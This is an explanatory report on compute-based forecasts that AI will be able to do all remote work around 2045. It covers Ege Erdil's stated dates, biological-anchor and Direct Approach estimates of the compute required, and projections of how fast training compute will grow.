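# Compute-based forecasts of full labor automation around 2045

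## What is being forecast, by whom, and for what date

To make a compute-based forecast, researchers estimate how much computing power is needed to build an AI system that can do a given body of human work, then project the year when that much will exist. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI who reasons largely in this way, predicted that around 2045 AI would be able to do every job a person can do through a computer.

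Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts full labor automation around 2045. Most people in the AI field expect it sooner, while Erdil thinks most people outside the field would find his date aggressive. He places his forecast between those of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything in two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who still allowed for more than a century. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors published earlier in the same month as Erdil's paper, is close to Amodei's forecast.

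### The forecasters

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress, especially computing power, and forecasts AI's economic effects. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he met Erdil through Metaculus, a forecasting website, when Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. He said Erdil knew more economics than almost any of his own fellow graduate students at Cambridge. Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher, studied computer science at Berkeley.

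The 2045 date is not Epoch's forecast, though people sometimes call it that. Barnett thought he and Erdil were roughly at opposite ends of the range of opinion inside the institute, and Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues there expected full automation much sooner than he did.

All three men left for Mechanize, a startup that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* on 17 April 2025, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". The company builds simulated workplaces and tests that developers can use to train AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In August 2026 Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The deal had closed by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*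 (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and Mechanize was to continue under another chief executive.

The best-known statements of the 2045 date come from people who were starting a company that same month to bring about full labor automation. Patel, who prompted them to give the date, had invested in the company. These interests would more likely bias a forecast toward an earlier date than a later one.

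### Compute and its units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24. Besiroglu estimated in 2025 that the computation used to train the largest AI models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

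Training compute is the computation used once to create a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. The forecasters estimate equivalents for the human brain. Erdil estimates that a human brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which corresponds to inference. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years (about 10^9 seconds), which is the figure Besiroglu gives for the brain's "training". Both numbers are rough equivalences, since neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic.

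Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if a later year's algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2023 algorithms needed for the same result, then 10^26 physical FLOP in that year count as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2023 terms.

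With these terms the method fits on one line. Write R for the compute threshold, meaning the training compute at which AI could do all the work in question, with the algorithms of the base year. Write E(t) for the effective compute that the largest training run will have in year t. The date T is the first year in which E(t) reaches R. Nobody knows R, so the forecaster gives it a probability distribution, and if the path of E(t) only rises, the distribution of dates follows:

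P(T ≤ t) = P(R ≤ E(t))

The median is the year when this probability reaches one half, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it. People in the field use "timeline" for either the whole distribution or its median. Nearly all the dates below are medians.

A forecaster's stated median can differ from the output of such a model. In a written discussion of timelines in November 2023, Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model of this family would turn out to have captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of it, his date would be near the much earlier one given by one of his opponents. His own date was later because he saw no other clear route to AI of this kind if the model was badly wrong.

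### What "AGI in 2045" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people in every area, and forecasters use it for events that could happen decades apart.

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This milestone is fairly narrow because it covers only jobs that people already did entirely remotely in 2023, and it excludes the hardest 1% of those. In March 2025, Erdil forecast a harder milestone, AI that could do any job that could in principle be done remotely, whether or not anyone does it that way today. In the rest of this report, "full automation of remote work" means this harder milestone.

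Both questions are about what AI can do, not whether employers have handed the jobs over. Even once an AI system can keep a firm's accounts, the firm still has to buy the service and reorganize its work around it, and somebody has to own enough chips to run all the copies. Erdil doesn't strictly separate capability from adoption. In the April 2025 essay, he writes about AI becoming able to do remote work, but one of his measures of how far it has to go is AI revenue of about $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for work that people could do remotely. Sellers of AI could collect that much only after most employers had switched.

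Full labor automation includes physical work. Erdil estimates that American jobs that could be done from home pay $7.4 trillion a year in wages, and Barnett and his co-founders put all American wages at about $18 trillion. On these figures, roughly three fifths of wages are for work that can't be done remotely, though the two estimates use different methods. Patel asked when a remote worker could be replaced, so the answer of 2045 doesn't directly apply to nurses or builders. Anyone who quotes it as the date for the end of all human labor is applying it to a later event.

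Economic growth is a fourth kind of endpoint, which statisticians could check. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, an Epoch podcast episode of 28 March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their dates for when the American or world economy would grow faster than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett also gave a date for growth above 30%. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth and in under three years at 30%. These thresholds could be reached before or after the other endpoints. Partial automation might produce 5% growth before AI can do everything. Erdil does not expect much acceleration until AI has already automated much of the economy, which is consistent with his forecast that 5% growth will come about five years after AI can do any remote job.

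Barnett's median forecast was 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, for AI capabilities that would suffice for 30% growth, and about 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. The dates differ because he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth of that size would follow, even with AI as good as people at everything. If the growth follows either at once or not at all, the chance of it by a given year is the chance of the capabilities by that year multiplied by 0.7 to 0.8. This product reaches 50% only when the chance of the capabilities reaches 63 to 71%, which happens years after it reaches 50%, even with no delay in the economy. If Barnett had been less than 50% sure that the growth would follow, its probability would never have reached 50%, and he would have had no median date for it.

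Some forecasts are for narrower events. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now gives dates for an "Automated Coder", defined in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The gap between such a date and 2045 reflects a difference in the events being forecast as much as a difference of opinion. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) places Erdil and Besiroglu on one chart with Kokotajlo, Amodei and others, as forecasters of AI that does most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. It plainly is for Erdil, whose date was for AI that can do "literally everything", while the chart covers only "most" purely cognitive labor.

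### The dates on record

The table lists forecasts made up to April 2025. The last column converts forecasts given as a number of years into calendar years by addition. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when she gave her forecast, and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI when he gave his.

| Stated | Forecaster | Event | Answer | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Cotra and colleagues | Erdil | AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | 40 years | 2063 |
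| | Cotra | same | 13 years | 2036 |
| | Kokotajlo | same | 4 years | 2027 |
| March 2025, Erdil and Barnett | Erdil | AI able to do any job that could be remote | about 30 years | 2055 |
| | Erdil | growth above 5% for a couple of years | about 35 years | 2060 |
| | Barnett | same | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
| | Barnett | growth above 30% | about 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
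| 17 April 2025, Patel | Erdil | AI able to do "literally everything" remote | around 2045 | 2045 |
| | Besiroglu | same | five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040 or 2041 |
| 26 April 2025, Erdil | Erdil | full automation of remote work | about 20 years | 2045 |

Erdil's forecasts from March and April 2025 disagree. In March he said about 30 years, which would be 2055, and within a month he was saying 2045. The choice of endpoint doesn't explain the gap, because the March question was only about ability, while the April essay relies partly on a measure that requires actual use. If anything, that should have made the April date later. The essay doesn't mention the March figure.

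The 17 April podcast episode, listed as *AGI is still 30 years away* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), adds to the confusion because its title fits what Erdil had said in March better than what he says in the recording. Patel hears "around 2045", and a minute later asks why it should take another 30 years. Anyone who knows only the title will think the forecast date is ten years later than the one given in the episode.

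Of the two, 2045 is the better figure to attribute to Erdil. He gave it twice in ten days, the second time in writing with an argument, whereas he gave the March figures in conversation and hedged them with "maybe" and "or something." But his stated median can differ by ten years from one month to the next, so the difference between 2045 and 2050 deserves little weight.

Erdil's estimate fell from 40 years to 30 between 2023 and March 2025, mainly, he said, because the revenue of AI companies had grown faster than he expected. The fall is also a little larger than it looks. The 2023 question covered 99% of the jobs that were already remote, but when he compared the two estimates he recalled it as covering any job that could in principle be done remotely. His March 2025 answer to the original, easier question should have been 30 years or less. His estimates had started to shorten long before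 the dialogue. He told Barnett that before he had looked into AI at all, he might have said 200 years for growth of 30%.

Erdil's forecast is spread widely around its median. In the April essay he gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, and his median was 20 years. This puts 30% of his probability before 2035, another 20% between 2035 and 2045, and the remaining half after 2045 or never. If full automation has not happened by 2035, his figures imply a 29% chance (20 in 70) that it will happen in the following ten years, about the same as he gave the first ten. Two points do not determine the whole distribution, but they suggest he thinks full automation could come in any decade from now on, so its arrival in 2033 would not be strong evidence against his forecast.

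Despite forecasting a late date, Erdil and Besiroglu are convinced that explosive growth will follow broad automation. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes their view as the economy doubling every year or two. Barnett and colleagues also expect explosive growth from completely automating labor.

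## Setting a distribution for the compute that full automation needs

The compute threshold R is the harder part of the forecast because nobody has built a system that can do all remote work, so nobody can measure how much training compute one takes. Forecasters instead estimate one amount that is probably too little and another that is probably enough, and spread their probability between the two.

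### Why compute

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives several reasons for forecasting from compute instead of from data or ideas. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on more hardware. Compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved about 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, predict fairly well how a model's error falls as compute grows. Compute also has a standard unit, which makes it easier to project.

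Besiroglu gave Patel a rougher argument. He counted the large capabilities that AI had gained in about ten years, such as game playing, language and abstract reasoning, and found roughly one for every three orders of magnitude of increase in training compute. He suggested that, for remote work, AI might still need coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound. If those are three separate capabilities and each requires the same increase in compute as before, they would take nine more orders of magnitude.

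Patel objected that reasoning had taken perhaps 1% of extra compute on top of an existing language model, so the next capabilities might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning takes so little compute only if you already have the language model, which nobody could have trained in 2015. That is a fair answer about the past, but the count of capabilities depends on judgment, since someone else could divide the same decade into two capabilities or ten.

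### A human lifetime and all of evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Full automation of remote work is a different event and could need more compute. She used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to count the computation that went into making a brain. Each way of counting is a "biological anchor".

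Her lowest anchor, a human lifetime, is the 10^24 FLOP that a person's brain performs while they grow up. If engineers' learning algorithms were as good as the brain's, training with that much compute would produce an adult's abilities.

Cotra thought AI developers' algorithms were much worse at learning than the human brain. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind gave AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a model would have to learn. She therefore raised the median by a factor of 1,000 to 10^27 FLOP, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

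She thought even a median of 10^27 FLOP was too low. It implied a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's, at about 10^23 FLOP, could already have produced a transformative model. It also implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion of compute would have been enough, an amount rich companies could have spent but hadn't. After accounting for this evidence, she put the median at 10^28 FLOP.

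Her highest anchor is evolution. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time, and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The argument for treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound is that natural selection found human intelligence by blind search, and researchers should be able to search at least as efficiently. The bound is shaky, though. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of it and estimates of how much they matter. Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons, but rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the animals' environment. One critic estimated that a molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take 10^60 FLOP. Erdil calculated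 how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support at the highest efficiency physics allows, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid his calculation with the energy efficiency of a human body or brain and got 2×10^40 or 6×10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's original estimate.

An anthropic effect may also make the estimate too low, because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution usually fails to do so, researchers should expect to need more computation than one success took. Ahuja and Schmidt put this correction at up to six orders of magnitude. The main argument that the estimate is too high is that evolution searches wastefully, which led the researcher Marius Hobbhahn to cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

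### Estimates in between

Most of Cotra's probability rests on a calculation about neural networks. She started with a model that does ten times as much computation as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Her central value is 10^16 FLOP. D is the number of data points, which she estimated from the model's number of parameters, or adjustable values (about 3×10^14 parameters). H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is a property of the training problem, unlike the time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do.

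Her medium-horizon case has a median H of about 8.8 hours, or 3×10^4 seconds, and a median requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP. These figures imply about 10^14 data points.

The weakness is the effective horizon, H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty; she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. In one of her sketches, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. With q at 0.2 the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and with q at 0.8 it is 15 minutes. The value of q is unknown, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

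In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo argued for the short end of the horizon range. He thought 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each, would probably be enough. If each short example lasts a second, the two parts take 10^14 seconds each, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute. By then Cotra had come to treat short-horizon training "plus tinkering" as the default, and she called this the biggest change behind her shorter timelines.

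Cotra's genome anchor still assumes a model that does as much computation as the brain, but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5×10^8. Evolution searched over compact genomes that build brains rather than over brains themselves, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. Each parameter would have to account for over a million times as much computation as in an ordinary network. And if genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns new video games as well as people do should have cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

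The table gives Cotra's medians, with the weights that Epoch AI reports.

| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
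| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux". David Roodman, a reviewer, directed his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* at her "ecumenical" approach of averaging rival hypotheses. Averaging lets the lifetime and evolution anchors set much of the width of her distribution, even though she was skeptical of both.

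Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 by letting AI speed up its own development. His median for the threshold was 10^36 FLOP with early-2020s algorithms, between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians. Because his model builds on hers, it is weak independent confirmation and has the same uncertainty about horizons. Davidson's version moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

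### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu looked for an upper bound that didn't depend on the brain. Their "Direct Approach" starts from scaling laws for language models. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) uses this approach to forecast dates.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Some loss is unavoidable because people's writing is not fully predictable. The rest is excess loss, and it shrinks as training compute C grows. Now suppose a judge reads a text and tries to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. If a person did write it, each token gives an ideal judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss. After k tokens the judge has

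k × (L(C) − L_min)

where L(C) is the model's loss and L_min the unavoidable part. While this total stays below what the judge needs to be confident, the model passes as human over k tokens. Real judges are worse than ideal ones, so the model can pass for longer.

The approach assumes that a model is as competent as a skilled person at a task if nobody can tell their outputs apart over the task's full length. Compute that gets a model to that point is therefore enough for the task, but other methods may need less, so the result is an upper bound rather than a central estimate. According to the explainer *Now this is forecasting*, Barnett and Besiroglu chose human-level performance at scientific tasks as the threshold.

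The bound is very sensitive to the length of the task. Suppose excess loss falls as C^−0.15, which is close to DeepMind's published "Chinchilla" scaling law. A task ten times as long needs excess loss ten times smaller, and therefore 10^(1/0.15) times the compute, which is between six and seven orders of magnitude more. Over such a large extrapolation, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the compute estimate. *Now this is forecasting* notes that Epoch later tried to replicate the Chinchilla result. It is also unclear whether producing indistinguishable text amounts to competence at work that involves acting, waiting for results and trying again.

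Many forecasters don't accept the approach. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's figures for algorithmic progress and investment with forecasts from a tournament (the XPT). The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, which the tournament forecasters had given less than a 20% chance when asked directly. Since they had supplied those inputs themselves, the gap must come largely from the compute requirement or from the framework.

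Barnett also distinguished his upper bound from his forecast. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an earlier version, he put a "reasonable hard upper bound" at about 10^40 FLOP and his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) complained that it used assumptions suited to an upper bound as a complete forecast. Barnett answered that his distribution was centered on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

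### Equal weight for every order of magnitude

The simplest way to turn two bounds into a distribution is a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude between them the same probability. If the bounds are 10^a and 10^b FLOP, then for any x between them

P(R ≤ x) = (log10 x − a) / (b − a)

Each order of magnitude gets 1/(b − a), and the median is 10^((a + b)/2).

A log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude between two bounds, is reasonable for someone who trusts both bounds and has no evidence favoring any scale in between. It also makes sense when most of the uncertainty comes from one factor, such as the horizon length, that could take any value over a wide range. It makes less sense when several independent factors of similar uncertainty multiply together, because their logarithms add and the sum tends toward a bell curve, with more probability in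 the middle. The sharp cutoffs are also artificial, since a prior that stops at 10^37 gives 10^36.9 the same density on a log scale as 10^30 but gives 10^37.1 none.

Cotra used log-uniform distributions only for horizon lengths. She used skewed bell curves on a logarithmic scale for the lifetime and evolution anchors, and her final distribution is a weighted mixture. Barnett's center and standard deviation also describe a bell curve. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil gave odds on dates but no formula for the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch model, relates compute to a growing share of tasks. Erdil is not known to have used a log-uniform distribution for the 2045 date, so the term is a reader's description of the broad, compute-based thinking behind that date.

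### A worked example, and what the upper bound does to it

These numbers are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. Suppose R is log-uniform from 10^24 FLOP, the raw lifetime figure, to 10^37 FLOP, one order of magnitude above Davidson's median. The range spans 13 orders of magnitude, so each gets 7.7% of the probability, and the median is 10^30.5 FLOP.

Developers have since trained models with about 10^27 FLOP, and these have not automated all work, so a forecaster can rule out everything below 10^27. This removes three of the 13 orders of magnitude, which held 23% of the probability. The remaining ten get 10% each, and the median rises to 10^32. Cotra did something similar, though less abruptly, when she raised her lifetime median. Strictly, the cutoff should be the effective compute of those models in base-year terms, which is higher than 10^27 FLOP.

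If developers pass 10^28 without success, the median rises again, but only by half an order of magnitude, to 10^32.5. The median therefore rises half as fast as the compute developers have tried, on a logarithmic scale. The probability assigned to each remaining order of magnitude increases from 10% to 11%.

The upper bound matters more because no experiment can determine it precisely. The next table keeps the lower bound at 10^27 FLOP and varies the upper bound. The last column gives the chance that a training run of 10^30 FLOP, in base-year terms, would be enough for full automation.

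| Upper bound | Who might choose it | Median | Per order of magnitude | Chance that 10^30 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | someone who thinks short-horizon training will do | 10^30 | 17% | 50% |
| 10^37 | the running example | 10^32 | 10% | 30% |
| 10^41 | someone who trusts Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^34 | 7% | 21% |
| 10^47 | someone who adds the largest anthropic correction | 10^37 | 5% | 15% |
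| 10^60 | someone who would simulate every molecule | 10^43.5 | 3% | 9% |

Whether the distribution is flat or bell-shaped matters much less than whether its upper bound is 10^37 or 10^41 FLOP. Barnett's bell curve has the same median as the log-uniform running example, 10^32 FLOP, and almost the same standard deviation (3 orders of magnitude against 2.9). It gives a 25% chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough, compared with 30% for the log-uniform distribution.

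So a critic can say that the result depends entirely on the chosen bounds. If two people have identical evidence but one sets a bound at 10^33 and the other sets it at 10^41, their medians differ by four orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distrusted biological anchors altogether, placed the right anchor for training compute somewhere between a human childhood and evolution, according to *Bio Anchors*, a collection of passages from Alexander's earlier review. That range spans 17 orders of magnitude on Cotra's figures. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her complicated model could depend on one or two inputs, and that many of the inputs were guesses.

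The best reply comes from Alexander's retrospective, where he reports that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, though he admits this may have been luck. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast dates. The error in Cotra's forecast came instead from the growth rate of effective compute, which turned out to be about 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she and Davidson had expected.

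The medians for upper bounds of 10^37 and 10^41 FLOP are two orders of magnitude apart. Using his growth figures, compute would cross that gap in about two years at 10.7-fold a year, or in under four at 3.6-fold. While compute grows this fast, even a large disagreement about the upper bound moves the median date by only a few years. But Erdil expected scaling to become increasingly difficult once training runs reached 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP. If he is right, crossing the same gap could take far longer, and the bounds would matter a lot, especially for anyone whose median is well above 10^30 FLOP.

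### Erdil's doubt about the framework itself

All these distributions, even the widest, assume that enough compute, with steadily improving algorithms, will eventually make full automation possible. In 2023, Erdil gave the framework a 50% chance of being right because he doubted that assumption. He considered 50% a high probability to give one class of models in such an uncertain field.

Cotra thought Erdil should go higher, as Cotra and colleagues record. She argued that compute scaling covers many routes, from agents built on language models to simulated evolution, and that recent progress favors the view that AI gets more capable as compute grows. Erdil agreed about recent progress, but said he would expect more compute to make AI more interesting even if scaling could never produce AGI. If so, impressive new models are only weak evidence against his doubt. He was also wary of his own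 reasoning, because the evolution anchor had seemed to him a solid upper bound until he noticed that it lacked an anthropic correction. He later decided that the correction made no practical difference, but he could have missed something else that did.

His date is thus a mixture of two cases:

P(T ≤ t) = 0.5 × P(T ≤ t | framework right) + 0.5 × P(T ≤ t | framework wrong)

At his 40-year median the left side is 0.5, so the two conditional probabilities must add up to one. For example, if the compute framework gave an 80% chance within 40 years, he would have to give a 20% chance if the framework is wrong. He named one other route, large advances in software, but found it "much less compelling".

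This gives Erdil's forecast a very long tail. He gave a one-third chance that AI would take more than 75 years to become able to replace 99% of remote jobs, and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why it should take 30 years after 2030 and not 3 or 300. Erdil said his median was not easy to justify, since he was "essentially just expressing the betting odds I would accept based on intuition". But he found it hard to believe that 300 years of hardware and software progress would not be enough.

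For intuitive odds they are remarkably regular. A simple curve, fitted here after the fact and not one that Erdil mentioned, comes close to all of them:

P(T > t) = 40 / (40 + t)

with t in years from 2023. It gives 50% at 40 years by construction, 35% at 75 years and 19% at 175. At the near end it gives a 7 to 9% chance within three or four years, and Erdil gave 6% for AGI by 2027. His April 2025 figures fit the same shape if 20 replaces 40. The curve then gives a 33% chance within ten years, where he said about 30%.

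On a curve like this, the expected remaining wait grows as years pass without such AI. Someone who accepted the 2023 version and then saw 40 years pass without it would have a median estimate of 80 more years.

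## Projecting how much compute will be available, and when

To turn the distribution for the compute threshold into dates, a forecaster has to project E(t), the effective compute of the largest training run in year t. In the running example, with its log-uniform threshold between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP, the chance that full automation is possible by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = (log10 E(t) − 27) / 10

Each order of magnitude of growth in effective compute adds ten percentage points to the probability. If effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the probability rises by seven points a year, and if growth drops to 0.1, it rises by one. Expecting fast growth now and slow growth later therefore implies a distribution of dates with a lot of probability in the next few years and a long, thin tail.

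### How fast training runs are growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (plausible range 4-fold to 6-fold), or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The running example starts from twice that, 10^27 FLOP in 2025, a difference equal to about five months of growth at the 5-fold rate. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so the recent trend is uncertain.

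Part of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If that trend continues, developers will reach the limit around 2027. Without longer runs, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, gets almost the same rate, 3.55-fold, by comparing the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Developers could make up the difference by buying even more chips or linking several sites.

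The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than that. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. A January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of global AI computing capacity at seven months, and the October figure was nine months. The comparison may overstate the slowdown, because the October figure covers only newly sold capacity and leaves out the surge of 2023.

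Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation. If two companies start with 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. Sustaining 4-fold growth would then require the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. This is the best current argument for expecting a slowdown around 2030.

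Besiroglu gave Patel a similar limit in April 2025. He thought there might be three or four orders of magnitude of scaling left before data centers, power and chip factories took a sizable share of world output. Starting from Grok 4's training compute, the limit would be between 5×10^29 and 5×10^30 FLOP. He also estimated that each big capability takes three orders of magnitude of scaling and that three such capabilities might still be missing, so physical scaling would supply only one of them.

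Cotra and colleagues record that in 2023 Erdil expected training runs to reach 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP, the range where he thought supply constraints would slow growth, in five to ten years, or between 2028 and 2033. Compute is somewhat ahead of that schedule. If training compute grows 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^30 in 2030. Construction plans roughly agree with this trend. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so nine months at that capacity would provide about 4×10^28 FLOP.

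### What physical limits allow by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several physical limits would allow by 2030. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
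| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first. Its power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4×10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last 3 times as long. Those changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or 6 gigawatts, when all American data centers were using about 20 gigawatts.

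The latency limit exists because data must pass through a network's layers one after another, so each training step takes some minimum time. Developers can process more tokens in parallel at each step, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens barely help. A large enough model therefore needs more steps than fit into a few months. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), which Erdil co-wrote, found that moving data between chips could become a problem much sooner, at about 2×10^28 FLOP, unless developers process far more tokens at once. On the current trend, training runs will reach that size in late 2027.

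Companies are building data centers faster than Epoch AI once expected. Epoch had argued that compute growth would slow because bigger clusters take longer to build, and gave Meta's Hyperion data center as an example, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest site today, and finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in about two years. Epoch also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year.

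### From compute to dates

At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the example's training runs grow from 10^27 FLOP in 2025 to 10^30.5 in 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same extrapolation and projects runs about 3,000 times larger by 2030.

After 2030, the example assumes growth of 0.1 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, roughly what better chips would provide if spending on them stopped rising. According to Epoch's May 2026 article, the performance per dollar of AI chips has historically improved by about 30% a year, or 0.11 orders of magnitude. Since 2023 it has improved faster, by 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Most of that gain came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips; before then it had hardly changed.

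The median threshold is 10^32 FLOP, so compute in 2030 is still 1.5 orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap takes ten years if compute grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and fifteen if it grows by 0.1. If algorithms don't improve, the median date is therefore between 2040 and 2045.

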